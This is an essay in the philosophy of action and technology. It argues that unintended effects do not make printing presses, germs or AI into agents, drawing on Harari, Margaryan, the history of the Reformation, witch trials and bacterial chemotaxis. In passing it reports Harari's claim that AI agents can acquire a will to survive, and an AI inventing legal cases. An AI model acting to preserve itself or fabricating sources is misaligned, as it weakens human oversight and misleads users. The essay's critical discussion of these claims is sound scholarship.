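# Whether Unintended Effects Make Tools and Machines Independent Agents

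## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

People often make, use or release things that have effects nobody intended. Engineers dam a river for electricity, and the fishing downstream collapses. A traveller brings an infection into a town that he only meant to visit. Some writers take such effects as a sign that the thing itself is an agent, which roughly means something that acts. Others see it only as a cause, something that has effects. The question belongs to the philosophy of action and of technology, and it has recently become a public question too, because it comes up in arguments about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is a tool.

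### The inference

The reasoning from unintended results to agency is short enough to set out in full:

1. A thing produced a certain result.
2. The maker of the thing did not intend that result.
3. Therefore the thing is an independent agent.

Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2 alone. The argument also depends on a general rule, usually unstated, that anything that produces a result its maker did not intend is an independent agent. Printing presses and germs are problems for that rule. Presses changed religion and politics in ways the first printers did not intend. Germs kill people, and a wild germ has no maker who could have intended the deaths. Even if the person who carried the germ counts as its maker, that person usually did not intend them either. Presses and germs therefore both pass steps 1 and 2, yet few people would say that a press acts.

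There are three ways to respond. The first is to keep the rule and count presses and germs as independent agents. The sociologist Bruno Latour came near to this by calling anything that makes a difference an actor, and Brey (2014), writing on the ethics of technology, reported that a number of authors count some or all technological artefacts as moral agents, though he himself prefers to treat them as "moral factors". But the term would then also cover a roof tile that comes loose in a gale and hits a pedestrian, since the tile passes steps 1 and 2 as well as any computer does. The second is to drop the rule and hold that unintended results show only causation. The third is to add a condition that presses and germs fail and that a dog, or perhaps some machine, meets. This looks the most promising, but anyone who wants to show that a machine is an agent must then show that it meets the added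 condition, and an unintended result is at most a reason to investigate whether it does.

A result that the maker did not bring about may be the doing of another person, such as the user, or of no one, in which case people ordinarily call it an accident. The inference seems persuasive partly because it assumes that every result is somebody's doing, so that if the maker did not do it, the tool or machine must have.

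### Harari's claim and Margaryan's reply

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the best-known public case for calling AI an agent. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his 2024 book *Nexus*, he said that every earlier technology was a tool because people decided how to use it. People decided what to print with a press and which cities to bomb with an atom bomb, but an AI starts to make such decisions itself. Harari's guest essay *Artificial Intelligence* adds that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it or compose a new holy book. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that in London on 5 October 2026 he again distinguished AI from the press and the bomb because it can make decisions by itself.

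His stated reason, then, is that AI makes decisions and comes up with new ideas. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) transcribes a speech he gave at Davos in January 2026, in which he added that AI learns and changes by itself and compared it to a knife that can choose between cutting salad and committing murder. His evidence for new ideas is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016 by playing outside the known strategies. Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) reports that he used this example in an interview with the newspaper El País. He does not appeal to unintended effects in any of these statements, and Google's engineers intended AlphaGo to win.

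Harari could hardly make that appeal, because he thinks that printing had dreadful effects and that the press is still a tool. *AI futures* (Martin, 2026), a review of *Nexus*, recounts the book's description of how print helped spread delusions about witches, and no inventor of printing can have been aiming at witch hunts. When Harari does connect agency with surprises, he uses agency to explain the surprises, not the reverse. In his essay, he attributes the many hard-to-imagine dangers of AI to the release of millions of agents into the world. Even if he is right that agents cause surprises, other things may cause them too, so causing surprises does not prove that something is an agent.

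Readers easily reverse the claim. Martin sums up the book's position by writing that AI has agency: "it doesn't always do what its creators ask". He mentions a chatbot whose replies nobody can predict and a legal brief in which the AI makes up cases. This is the numbered inference, or something very close to it. Chatbots may or may not be agents, but unwelcome or unpredictable output does not show that they are. A jammed photocopier does not do what its user asks, and nobody can predict how a pair of dice will fall.

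Harari's own argument also has a weakness, in its use of the word "decide". In a passage of *Nexus* that Monday Morning Memo's *facebook algorithms what they do* reprints, he writes that Facebook's algorithms made decisions by themselves in 2016–17 and were more like newspaper editors than printing presses, because they recommended the hate-filled posts of Wirathu, a Buddhist monk in Myanmar. The algorithms did select posts, which a printing press does not do. But a coin-sorting machine also selects when it sorts coins by size, and nobody says it makes decisions. If Facebook's algorithms decided something and the coin sorter does not, they must have selected in a different way, and the comparison with an editor does not explain how.

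In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School, quotes a version of Harari's claim from The Daily Show and replies to it. She distinguishes people who talk of AI as a competitor, as a collaborator and as a tool, and places Harari in the first group. She argues that AI is a tool because being an agent means acting with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, and machines are not currently capable of these.

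The four features match those that the psychologist Albert Bandura describes in *Agency*. Intentionality means forming intentions that include a plan for carrying them out. Forethought means setting goals for oneself and foreseeing likely outcomes, so that expectations guide present actions. Self-reactiveness means self-regulation. Bandura's *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior* (2007) explains that people adopt personal standards and monitor and regulate their conduct by them. Self-reflection is the ability to examine one's own functioning.

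Bandura defines agency from the outset as a human capability. If his four features were required of every kind of agent, they would probably exclude foxes and one-year-old children, though most people would say that both do things. Margaryan also does not go through the features and give evidence that machines lack each one. Part of her case is about how people should treat AI, which she thinks should stay firmly under human control and serve human purposes. A person can accept this and still think AI is an agent, much as guard dog owners can think the same about their dogs.

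To some extent, Harari and Margaryan disagree because they define "agent" differently. Harari doesn't require an agent to have an inner life. At Davos he said that AIs have neither a body nor a mind, and that there is so far no evidence that they feel anything. Margaryan requires an agent to be able to examine itself. A machine could therefore meet Harari's standard and fail Margaryan's without either of them being wrong about the machine. But producing an unintended result doesn't make something an agent by either standard.

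### Causes, tools and agents

English speakers also use "agent" for mere causes, which makes the confusion worse. A cleaning agent, for example, is a chemical. The historian Eisenstein (1979) called her book *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, but that title commits her only to the claim that the press made a large difference.

A cause here is a difference-maker, meaning anything without which the result would have been different. This definition is broad enough that a dropped match, the dry grass and the oxygen in the air all count as causes of a forest fire. An agent is something that acts, as opposed to something that only has effects. *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines* gives a similar minimal definition, a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers disagree about what acting requires, which the definition leaves open.

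An artefact is a thing that people have made or modified for a purpose, and a tool is an artefact that someone uses to do something. A natural process, such as an infection or a flood, runs without anyone having designed it, though people can start one or make it worse. Something can be neither a tool nor an agent, or it can be both. A landmine forgotten in a field is neither, because it is an artefact that nobody is using and it does not act. A sheepdog is both, because breeders have modified it for a purpose, a shepherd uses it, and it also acts. So even if AI is more than a tool, it may not be an agent, and if it is an agent, people could still use it as a tool.

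Something is goal-directed if it selects and adjusts what it does to bring about a certain result. Many things repeatedly reach the same end state without being goal-directed. A ball rolls to the bottom of a slope, but it stops at a wall placed in its path, whereas a hungry cat would go round the wall to reach food. In *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, Bandura (2017) argues that a future state cannot cause a person's present behaviour, but the goal that the person now visualizes can govern it. Whether a machine would need anything like a visualized goal is a harder question, which formal tests of agency are one attempt to settle.

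### Whose intention?

An effect is unintended by a particular person, whether the maker, the user or someone else, and Harari's knife shows why we have to specify which. Suppose a cutler makes a kitchen knife and a murderer kills with it. The knife produced a wound that its maker did not intend, so steps 1 and 2 hold, and the knife counts as an independent agent even though the murderer is deliberately using it as a tool. The puzzle disappears once we add that the user intended the death. Martin's legal brief has the same gap. The person who asked for the brief did not want invented cases, but what the AI's creators wanted is a separate question.

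Unintended is also different from unforeseen. An outcome is unintended if the person did not aim at it and unforeseen if the person did not expect it. Infobae reports a comparison of Harari's in which people clear a forest to build a city and tell the animals that they will have to go. The builders know what will happen to the animals, but their aim is the city, so they foresee the loss without intending it. An outcome can also be intended but unforeseen, as when someone buys a lottery ticket aiming to win but not expecting to. AlphaGo's makers intended it to win but could not have foreseen all the moves it would win with. Surprise depends on what people knew beforehand, so a machine may astonish its user while doing only what its maker expected.

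### Four kinds of independence

The word "independent" in step 3 can refer to independence of outcome, which means that what happened was not what the maker intended. Even a match can be independent in this sense. A hiker might drop one and start a hillside fire that neither the hiker nor the match factory wanted.

A wind-up clock has independence of operation because, once wound, it runs without anyone steering it. As long as it keeps good time, it has no independence of outcome, because that is what the clockmaker intended.

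A thing has independence of control when it selects and corrects its own outputs to reach a result. A guide dog does this when it leads its owner round a bicycle on the pavement, or looks for a gap when scaffolding blocks the way. Trainers also teach guide dogs to refuse an order that would take the owner into traffic, so a dog can disobey its user while doing exactly what its trainer intended.

A grown child has independence of goals, meaning that she pursues goals of her own and not merely those her makers gave her. For example, her parents raised her to take over the farm, but she goes to sea because she prefers to. It is hard to say what makes a goal her own, since her parents also shaped her wishes. The working guide dog does not obviously have this independence, because other people decide what its work is for.

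Harari's examples mostly concern control. In one that Infobae reports, someone gives an AI millions of dollars and tells it to make more, so the AI buys and sells companies. If such a system worked as he describes, it would choose its own means to the investor's goal. At Davos he made a far larger claim, about goals, when he said that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. He cited no experiment to support it in the speech.

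The match has independence of outcome without control, and the guide dog has control without independence of outcome, so having one doesn't show that a thing has the other. Together, steps 1 and 2 amount to the claim that a thing produced something its maker did not intend, which is the definition of independence of outcome and of nothing else on the list. Concluding from this that the thing is an "independent agent" changes the meaning of "independent". To find out whether a thing controls what it does, one has to put something in its way and see whether it corrects course, because an unintended result doesn't show whether it would.

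## What did the printing press do that its makers did not intend?

People's actions have unintended effects even when no machine is involved. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons for this in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. The first is ignorance, since people often cannot know enough to predict the results of their actions. The second is error, such as assuming that what worked last time will work again. The third, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is that people can want one result so much that they don't consider the others. The fourth is that people do what their basic values require, regardless of the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, which required believers to work hard and live simply, and so made some of them rich enough to stop living simply. The fifth is the self-defeating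 prediction, a public forecast that fails because people hear it and change what they do.

Merton was writing about unforeseen rather than unintended results, but his list is useful here because every item on it is a fact about people. If ignorance, haste and conviction explain what followed from printing, we don't need to suppose that the press was an agent. *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) traces the term "unintended consequences" back to Merton and argues that people now use it to dismiss ethical and political concerns about technology. The term is easiest to use this way when nobody asks whose intention is meant.

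### From indulgences to Luther

Johann Gutenberg invented Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and his Bible was on sale by 1455. The Church soon became one of the new trade's biggest customers, as Jared Rubin (2012) recounts in *Printing and Protestants*. It ordered papal bulls, liturgical books, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, which were certificates promising to reduce the punishment due for sins. Many monasteries welcomed printers into their quarters. By 1500 printers had produced nearly eight million books, most of them religious and in Latin.

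In 1517 Martin Luther, a friar and professor at Wittenberg, attacked the trade in indulgences in his Ninety-five Theses. He circulated them privately at first, but printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel quickly published editions, even though orders for indulgences had helped the printing trade grow. University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?* quotes the historian A. G. Dickens, who thought that Luther's thirty publications between 1517 and 1520 probably sold well over 300,000 copies.

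Merton's reasons fit this story fairly well, except for the self-defeating prediction, which has no obvious part in it. Gutenberg could not have known about a dispute that began nearly fifty years after his death. Church officials wanted many copies quickly and had little reason to ask who else might hire the printers later. Luther acted from conviction. The officials may also have made an error, if they expected to contain Luther as their predecessors had contained earlier dissenters.

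The story doesn't show how much printing mattered, however, because Luther's ideas might have spread without it. Dickens called Lutheranism "from the first a child of the printed book", but the historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, whom Rubin quotes, called a very similar thesis "ridiculous".

### Did presses make cities Protestant?

Rubin tested this statistically by recording whether cities across Central and Western Europe had a press by 1500 and whether they were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In a simple comparison, cities with presses were, if anything, less likely to turn Protestant. But printers tended to settle in large cities and in the seats of bishops, which were slower to accept the Reformation for other reasons. Rubin therefore controlled for the cities' size, their bishops and universities, their political status, and their distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich,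 where the reformer Huldrych Zwingli preached. Cities with presses were then somewhat more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 1600, but there was no clear difference in 1530. The 1530 result is a problem for the theory, because pamphlets should have mattered most at the beginning.

Rubin suspected that something he could not measure, such as how many people could already read, was hiding the effect. To get round this, he used each city's distance from Mainz. The early printers were Gutenberg's apprentices or business partners, and they kept the recipe for metal type to themselves, so the craft spread outwards from Mainz. Distance from Mainz should not have affected a city's religion in any other way. So if cities near Mainz turned Protestant more often than similar cities further off, presses are the likely reason. Economists call a measure used in this way an instrument. With it, the estimates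 become much larger:

| Year | Extra chance of being Protestant with a press, allowing for city characteristics | The same, also using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear difference | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 percentage points | 43.6 percentage points |
| 1600 | 11.0 percentage points | 28.7 percentage points |

These figures come from the working paper. In the journal article of the same name, Rubin (2014) put the effect by 1600 at 29 percentage points or more.

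The large gap between the columns means that the result depends heavily on the instrument, distance from Mainz. Rubin found that this distance did not predict which cities had bishops or imperial privileges, or which were growing fastest. These checks make the assumption more plausible, but they cannot rule out every other way that distance from Mainz could have affected a city's religion. When he used a different statistical method, the results were weaker, and the estimate for 1600 was negative, though not significantly different from zero. Most of the evidence also comes from the Holy Roman Empire, a patchwork of mainly German territories where some cities changed religion and others did not. Spain and Italy had no such variation to study.

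Even a reliable estimate would not show how presses had their effect. Cheap pamphlets may have converted people, or printing may have strengthened a middle class that already had reasons to oppose the Church, a possibility Rubin takes from Eisenstein. His data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they record only whether a city had a press. For the same reason, the estimate is a net figure that includes any effect of the Church's own printing.

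Even if the largest figure is right, and many cities would have stayed Catholic in 1530 without a press, that would not show that presses were agents. The same method could measure the effect of almost anything on a city's religion. Rubin's calculations also account for whether a city lay on a river or the sea, and a large effect there would not have led anyone to conclude that rivers are agents.

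### Witch trials and the book that recommended them

European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them. Harari uses the witch hunts as an example of the harm printing did, and some evidence supports the connection. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, the first printed handbook for witch-hunters. It described witches as conspirators in league with the devil and gave judges instructions for investigating, interrogating and convicting them. Printers in nine cities produced 28 editions by 1650.

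Researchers have compared the dates of these editions with the first recorded witch trials in 553 Central European cities. On average, about one edition had appeared in the previous ten years. When nearly three had appeared, a city's odds of holding its first trial were about 30 per cent higher. Cities were also more likely to start holding trials if nearby cities had recently done so, or if they had many trading partners. A city's distance from the places that printed the book made no detectable difference.

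This is weaker evidence of causation than it may seem. The number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that changed across the region at the same time could produce the same pattern. Printers may also have reissued the book because interest in witches was already growing. Only five of the nine printing cities held trials, which counts against the idea that printers were serving local demand, but they could have been serving readers elsewhere. The figures also leave out the countryside and cover only each city's first trial, so they do little to explain why some hunts became so large.

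Individual cases give more direct evidence that people acted on the book. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489 while weighing charges against local residents, and authorities in Trier explicitly used it to justify trials in the early 1580s. Kramer intended such witch hunts, though Gutenberg did not. Church authorities had obstructed Kramer's earlier persecutions, and he aimed the book at princes and their courts so that they would take up the work. He used the press roughly as the murderer used the cutler's knife, for a purpose its maker did not intend.

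### What Eisenstein meant by an agent of change

People have credited printing with great power for centuries. *Revolutions in Communication* (Kovarik, 2011) quotes the philosopher Francis Bacon, who ranked printing with gunpowder and the compass and thought that no empire or sect had influenced human affairs more than these three inventions.

Eisenstein made a more limited claim. She wrote in her preface that she would have liked to call the early printer her "agent of change", since she regarded printers as the true protagonists of the book. She named the tool instead, partly to make cataloguing simpler. She also used "printing press" as shorthand for a group of changes that included metal type and oil-based ink, and her account starts from the print shops that opened in many cities rather than from one device in Mainz. She pointed out that she had written "an agent" rather than "the agent"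 because she did not think printing explained everything. She argued that printing changed how learned people collected, stored and exchanged information, and so brought together factors that had long been present. For example, scholars in different countries could now discuss the same page of the same edition.

According to Stallybrass, the historian Adrian Johns argues in *The Nature of the Book* that printed books were no more fixed, reliable or standardized than manuscripts, that they often sold in small numbers to narrow groups, and that readers received them in very different ways. Stallybrass adds that most scholars in the field think Johns finally discredited Eisenstein's thesis. On Johns's account, readers came to trust printed books because people and institutions worked to make them trustworthy. Printers and booksellers had to build reputations, and guilds had to deal with piracy.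 People had therefore given print the power that Eisenstein found in it.

The two historians debated this in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Eisenstein defended her thesis in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, Johns responded in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*, and Eisenstein closed with a short reply. Johns's point about institutions is good, but it doesn't show that the press made little difference. Guilds could not have policed printed copies without a press to make them, and it may have taken both the press and the guild to produce a book that readers trusted. The dispute is about how much the press contributed and how far its effects depended on other things, not whether it acted as an agent.

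### Who chose what?

To see where the decisions lay, we can follow one of Luther's pamphlets from the press to a city council.

The press printed whatever type the printer had set. The same machine could print an indulgence and then an attack on indulgences, and it would work the same way for both.

Printers chose what to print, and business conditions affected their choices. There was no copyright and books were expensive to transport, so works mostly spread when printers in other towns made their own editions. *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, a column on Naked Capitalism (2015), draws on research that identified the firms behind individual books and pamphlets in over 190 cities and towns, 55 of which had printing before 1517. Cities with more printing firms went on to produce more Protestant works, even after the researchers accounted for how much and what kind of material those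 cities had printed before. One explanation is that printers with competitors had more reason to take on a risky author who sold well, and that a controlled market made it easier to keep such authors out.

Luther chose the words in his pamphlets. Reformers wrote their pamphlets to be read aloud, and these were usually about eight pages long, which made them cheap and easy to hide. For people who couldn't read, the reformers also produced broadsheets with caricatures of the pope.

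Pedlars called out pamphlet titles to help sales, and literate bystanders read the text to others. Preachers repeated the ideas from the pulpit, where they could reach people who would never buy a pamphlet. Anyone who heard the ideas could still remain unconvinced. Rubin found that 43 per cent of German-speaking cities that had produced a religious pamphlet before 1530 became Protestant, compared with 30 per cent of those that had not, but this gap could easily be due to chance.

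Presses made it easier for people to learn what Luther thought, but city councils decided how to respond. In Strasbourg and Ulm the councils brought in preachers who favoured reform. Some councillors in such cities wanted the Church's property, and others were under pressure from preachers and the public. Elsewhere the authorities rejected or suppressed the Reformation, even in Cologne, one of the largest printing centres in the German lands.

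Gutenberg did not intend the spread of Luther's teaching, but Luther did, at least once it was under way. He called printing "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace" because it carried the Gospel forward. Merton warned that people sometimes claim afterwards to have intended what happened, like a rider who is thrown from his horse and says he was only dismounting. We needn't rely on Luther's word, though, because he kept writing for publication year after year. But he didn't intend everything that followed. He had first hoped to reform the Church from within, and he rejected the grievances of the German peasants who rebelled in 1524–26.

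Other Protestants also saw printing as a gift from God. First Things' *The Typographical Reformation* cites John Foxe, the English historian of Protestant martyrs, as speaking for many of them. They believed God intended the Reformation, even though Gutenberg did not. A reader who doesn't share their faith can leave God out of the explanation without attributing that intention to the press.

### Results that nobody intended

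In *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, the American philosopher of technology Don Ihde (2008) defines the "designer fallacy" as the belief that designers can build into a technology the purposes and uses it will have. This belief is one of the assumptions behind the inference from unintended effects to agency. Ihde modelled the term on the "intentional fallacy", which literary critics use for the mistake of treating an author's intention as settling what a poem means. If he is right, people normally find uses that the designer never thought of, such as opening paint tins with screwdrivers. An unintended use would be a sign of agency only if things ordinarily did just what their designers had in mind, so that any departure needed a special explanation.

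Ihde's point applies best to results that some later user wanted. The wars between Catholics and Protestants, which continued on and off until the mid-seventeenth century, may be different. Rulers and commanders intended particular campaigns, but perhaps none of them intended generations of fighting. Each side wanted to win or at least survive, and the wars lasted partly because each could stop the other from winning. Printing's contribution to this is much harder to measure than the number of Protestant cities, but if it was large, then the generations of fighting were a result of printing that neither the inventor nor any user intended.

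The lack of a Luther or a Kramer to credit or blame here does not strengthen the case that the press is an agent. Thinking that it does again assumes that every result is somebody's doing. Drivers who all leave work at five o'clock produce a traffic jam that none of them wants, and we don't explain the jam by attributing intentions to the road.

Making the agency of the press depend on what people intended also creates a problem. A historian might find a letter proving that a royal minister had secretly planned for the wars to last for generations. If the press was an agent only because nobody intended that result, we would then have to conclude that it had never been one, even though we had learned nothing new about the press.

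It is more useful to look at what happened when printers met an obstacle. Early printers often moved from place to place, first to the commercial centres and then to the university towns, wherever they could sell the most books. When trade was poor in one place, they tried another, while their presses moved only when somebody transported them.

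## Are germs agents?

Germs are a harder case than presses because many bacteria can swim. The claim that an epidemic changed history is easy to confuse with the claim that the microbe that caused it acts.

The Black Death supports the first claim. It killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. Labourers who survived could ask for higher wages, which the English Parliament tried to stop by statute in 1351. Historians still disagree about how much the plague weakened serfdom, since landlords in parts of eastern Europe later tightened their hold on the peasants. But few doubt that Europe would have developed differently without the plague.

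The bacterium *Yersinia pestis*, which fleas carry from rats to people, causes plague. We can't learn whether it is an agent from wage records and burial registers, because they would look much the same if a poison had killed the same people at the same time. To find out, we need to look at what bacteria do.

### How a bacterium finds food

Biologists know most about *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, usually harmlessly. It can swim towards useful chemicals and away from some harmful ones, an ability called chemotaxis.

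Each cell has six to eight flagella, stiff filaments that rotate like corkscrews. When they turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell "tumbles", which leaves it facing a new way but in roughly the same place. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a run lasts about one second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second. An average run covers 35 micrometres, more than ten times the length of the cell. Even during a run the cell drifts off course, because the random jostling of the water can turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds.

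Tumbles are too haphazard for the cell to aim at food. What it can do is run for longer when things are improving. It is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at its two ends while swimming, as *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains, so it compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. This works as follows:

1. Molecules of an attractant, such as a sugar or an amino acid, bind to receptors in the cell's membrane.
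2. The receptors then reduce the activity of an enzyme called CheA, which normally attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY.
3. CheY with phosphate attached makes the flagella turn clockwise. When there is less of it, the cell tumbles less often and its runs last longer.
4. Meanwhile, two other enzymes adjust the receptors by adding or removing small chemical tags called methyl groups. This takes longer than the binding, and it gradually cancels the effect of the attractant.

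The methyl groups work as a short-term memory, according to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*. They still reflect the earlier concentration when receptor binding already reflects the present one, and the difference determines how often the cell tumbles. If the concentration stops changing, the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling, however much attractant there is. *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* calls this "perfect adaptation" and notes that the cell therefore responds only to changes in concentration. The system is so sensitive that it can respond to a change in receptor occupancy as small as about one part in a thousand, according to *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*.

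Suppose a cell swims at 30 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds when they happen to lead towards food and 1 second when they lead away. After one run each way, it is 15 micrometres closer to the food, although it never picked a direction. If an experimenter moves the food, the cell tumbles more often on its old course and drifts towards the food's new position.

### Three conditions for agency

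Whether this makes the bacterium an agent depends on what agency requires. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) complained that most definitions relied on words such as "action" and "goal" without explaining them. They proposed three conditions they consider necessary and together sufficient for agency.

One condition for agency is individuality, which means that the system sets itself apart from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A living cell has a boundary whether or not anybody draws one, because it makes and repairs its own membrane.

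Another is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is the active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is surprisingly difficult to define. It can't mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird uses the energy of the wind and is still doing something. Nor does it always show in the movement. A person who falls off a cliff and a person who dives off it move in almost the same way after the first instant. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent changes some of the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other, and they write this as three equations:

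- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions on their interaction. Under the first two equations, each side affects how the other changes, as with a falling stone and the air around it. Under the third, the system's own state also changes p, which stands for some of those conditions, during some period T. A diver does this when she pushes off the rock with her legs, after which gravity pulls her down. For *E. coli*, p could be the direction in which the flagella turn.

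The remaining condition is normativity, which means that the system regulates the interaction by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. For a bacterium, the basic norm is to keep itself going, because the reactions that make up the cell run down if it can't get what they need. The table gives the verdicts that Barandiaran and colleagues reach on five cases:

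| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten keeping warm against its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | yes | yes | yes | yes |

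The bacterium passes the last row if the way it swims depends on how well it is keeping itself going. Much of what *E. coli* does doesn't depend on this. Most of its receptors respond to the attractant itself, and the cell will swim towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. But it also has a receptor, Aer, that responds to changes in the cell's own energy production, which is closer to what normativity requires. *E. coli* therefore has a good claim to be an agent under this definition, though the swimming guided by Aer supports that claim better than the rest.

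### Why viruses have a weaker claim

A virus particle outside a cell does far less. It consists of genetic material in a protein coat, sometimes surrounded by a membrane. It has no metabolism and cannot propel itself. It drifts until it touches a cell with a surface molecule it can bind to, and this contact triggers changes that let its genetic material enter the cell.

Barandiaran and colleagues don't include viruses among their cases, but a virus particle seems to fail all three of their conditions. It did not make its own coat and can't repair it. Their full definition requires a network of processes that keep each other going and would run down if separated, and a virus particle has no such processes. Its one big change is triggered by contact with a cell, much as a mousetrap is triggered by a mouse. Damage makes the particle less likely to infect anything, but the particle does nothing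 to avoid the damage or make up for it. It is not even an agent in the weakest sense that the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes, which Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, summarises as any source of action whose motive force is internal.

Whether a virus is an agent is less clear when it is inside a cell. Lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, can multiply at once and burst the cell, or it can insert its DNA into the bacterium's and stay dormant. Which it does depends partly on how well fed the cell is and how many viruses have entered it. This is a kind of regulation, and some biologists think the living form of a virus is the infected cell rather than the particle. But the bacterium supplies the energy and the machinery for making proteins, so it is hard to say where the virus ends and the cell begins. A system that meets the individuality condition should have a clear boundary.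 A virus may therefore have some claim to be an agent, but a weaker one than a bacterium has.

### Does it help to call a bacterium an agent?

Fulda (2017), a philosopher of biology, argues in *Natural Agency* that bacteria don't have to think to be agents. If agency required thought, bacteria would have to be either mere automata or thinkers. He holds that they are neither, because they adapt too well to be mere automata but lack a thinker's open-ended responsiveness to reasons. On his account, an agent is something that can respond to "affordances", the opportunities its surroundings offer for reaching its goals, and agency comes in degrees.

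In an earlier conference abstract, *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency* (2013), Fulda wrote that all natural agents have biological goals, but only cognitive agents, those that think, can act regardless of whether their goals are biological. A person can go on hunger strike, for instance, but as far as anyone knows, a bacterium can't do anything similar. A later paper, *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, compares a cheetah chasing a gazelle with an amoeba hunting smaller single-celled creatures. Only the cheetah has a brain, but both adjust to what their prey does, and Fulda thinks this justifies explaining the behavior of both by their goals.

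DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, object that this kind of explanation adds nothing to science. They are attacking a strong version of the idea, on which neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. One of their examples is how *E. coli* switches foods. When glucose is scarce and lactose is present, a group of genes switches on and the cell begins to digest lactose. Biologists can explain this without calling it a decision. They know that the switch works through proteins that respond to the two sugars, and that it evolved because bacteria that could use both foods probably left more descendants. DiFrisco and Gawne think this leaves nothing for agency to explain. Appealing to agency doesn't improve predictions either. If we say that a wound heals because the organism is pursuing the goal of healing, we still can't predict which wounds will fail to heal.

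DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that anyone can discover what a bacterium's goals are. A person can tell us what she is trying to do, but for a bacterium we have only its behaviour, and many goals may fit the same behaviour. We can't take the goal to be the state in which an organism reliably ends up, because animals reliably end up dead and death isn't their goal. They also don't accept that simple organisms must have a little agency because complex ones evolved from them. Birds evolved from dinosaurs without wings, but it doesn't follow that those dinosaurs could fly a little. This last point weakens Fulda's case less than it might seem to, because he argues from what bacteria do now, not from what evolved from their ancestors.

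The British science writer Philip Ball defends biological agency against this critique in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*. He accepts that agency comes from ordinary mechanisms that evolved by natural selection, and he agrees that some of its supporters have claimed too much. But he thinks DiFrisco and Gawne mistake a phenomenon for a theory. Nobody gives up the word "photosynthesis" because chemists can describe the reactions involved, and agency can likewise be real even if we can explain it entirely by mechanisms. Ball adds that natural selection leaves a lot unexplained. It explains why hares run from foxes, but to understand why a particular hare turned left, we'd need to know about the ground, how tired the hare was and how close the fox had come.

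Ball's other main example is less convincing. He writes that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues a bacterium just as a fox pursues a hare, only with simpler feedback between sensing and movement. But phages can't swim, so they don't chase bacteria. They drift in the liquid until they bump into a suitable cell. A white blood cell hunting a bacterium would have been a better example, because it detects chemicals from the bacterium and follows them to it.

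Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports that the two sides still disagree. DiFrisco told the magazine that talk of an organism's decisions is just a convenient way of referring to a mechanism. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work he and Gawne had criticised, replied that her idea of agency involves only physical processes and that scientists can test it. Even the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who thinks that all living things can act, said that what the concept adds is "a really key question". The essay is sympathetic to biological agency but acknowledges that nobody yet has a theory of it that could guide research.

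DiFrisco and Gawne seem right that "because it is an agent" is a poor explanation of how *E. coli* finds sugar. The account of CheA and CheY explains it much better. But Ball is right that this doesn't settle whether *E. coli* is an agent. A bacterium that corrects its course differs from a virus that drifts, and a word for that difference can be useful even if it doesn't explain how the difference arises. Whether "agent" is the best word is partly a matter of choice. Neither side counts the harm a microbe does as evidence that it is an agent.

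### The deadliest germs are not the best candidates

The harm a germ does seems a poor guide to whether it is an agent. The plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, has close relatives that can swim, but it has lost the use of its flagella. It still maintains its own membrane and regulates itself in other ways, for example by making different proteins in a warm mammal than in a cooler flea, so it can probably meet the three conditions for agency without chemotaxis (moving toward or away from chemicals). But the *E. coli* in a healthy person's gut has at least as good a claim to be an agent as the bacterium that caused the Black Death.

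Viruses show this more clearly. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, yet the smallpox virus has a weaker claim to be an agent than *E. coli*. Of these germs, harmless *E. coli* has done the least harm but probably regulates its own behaviour best.

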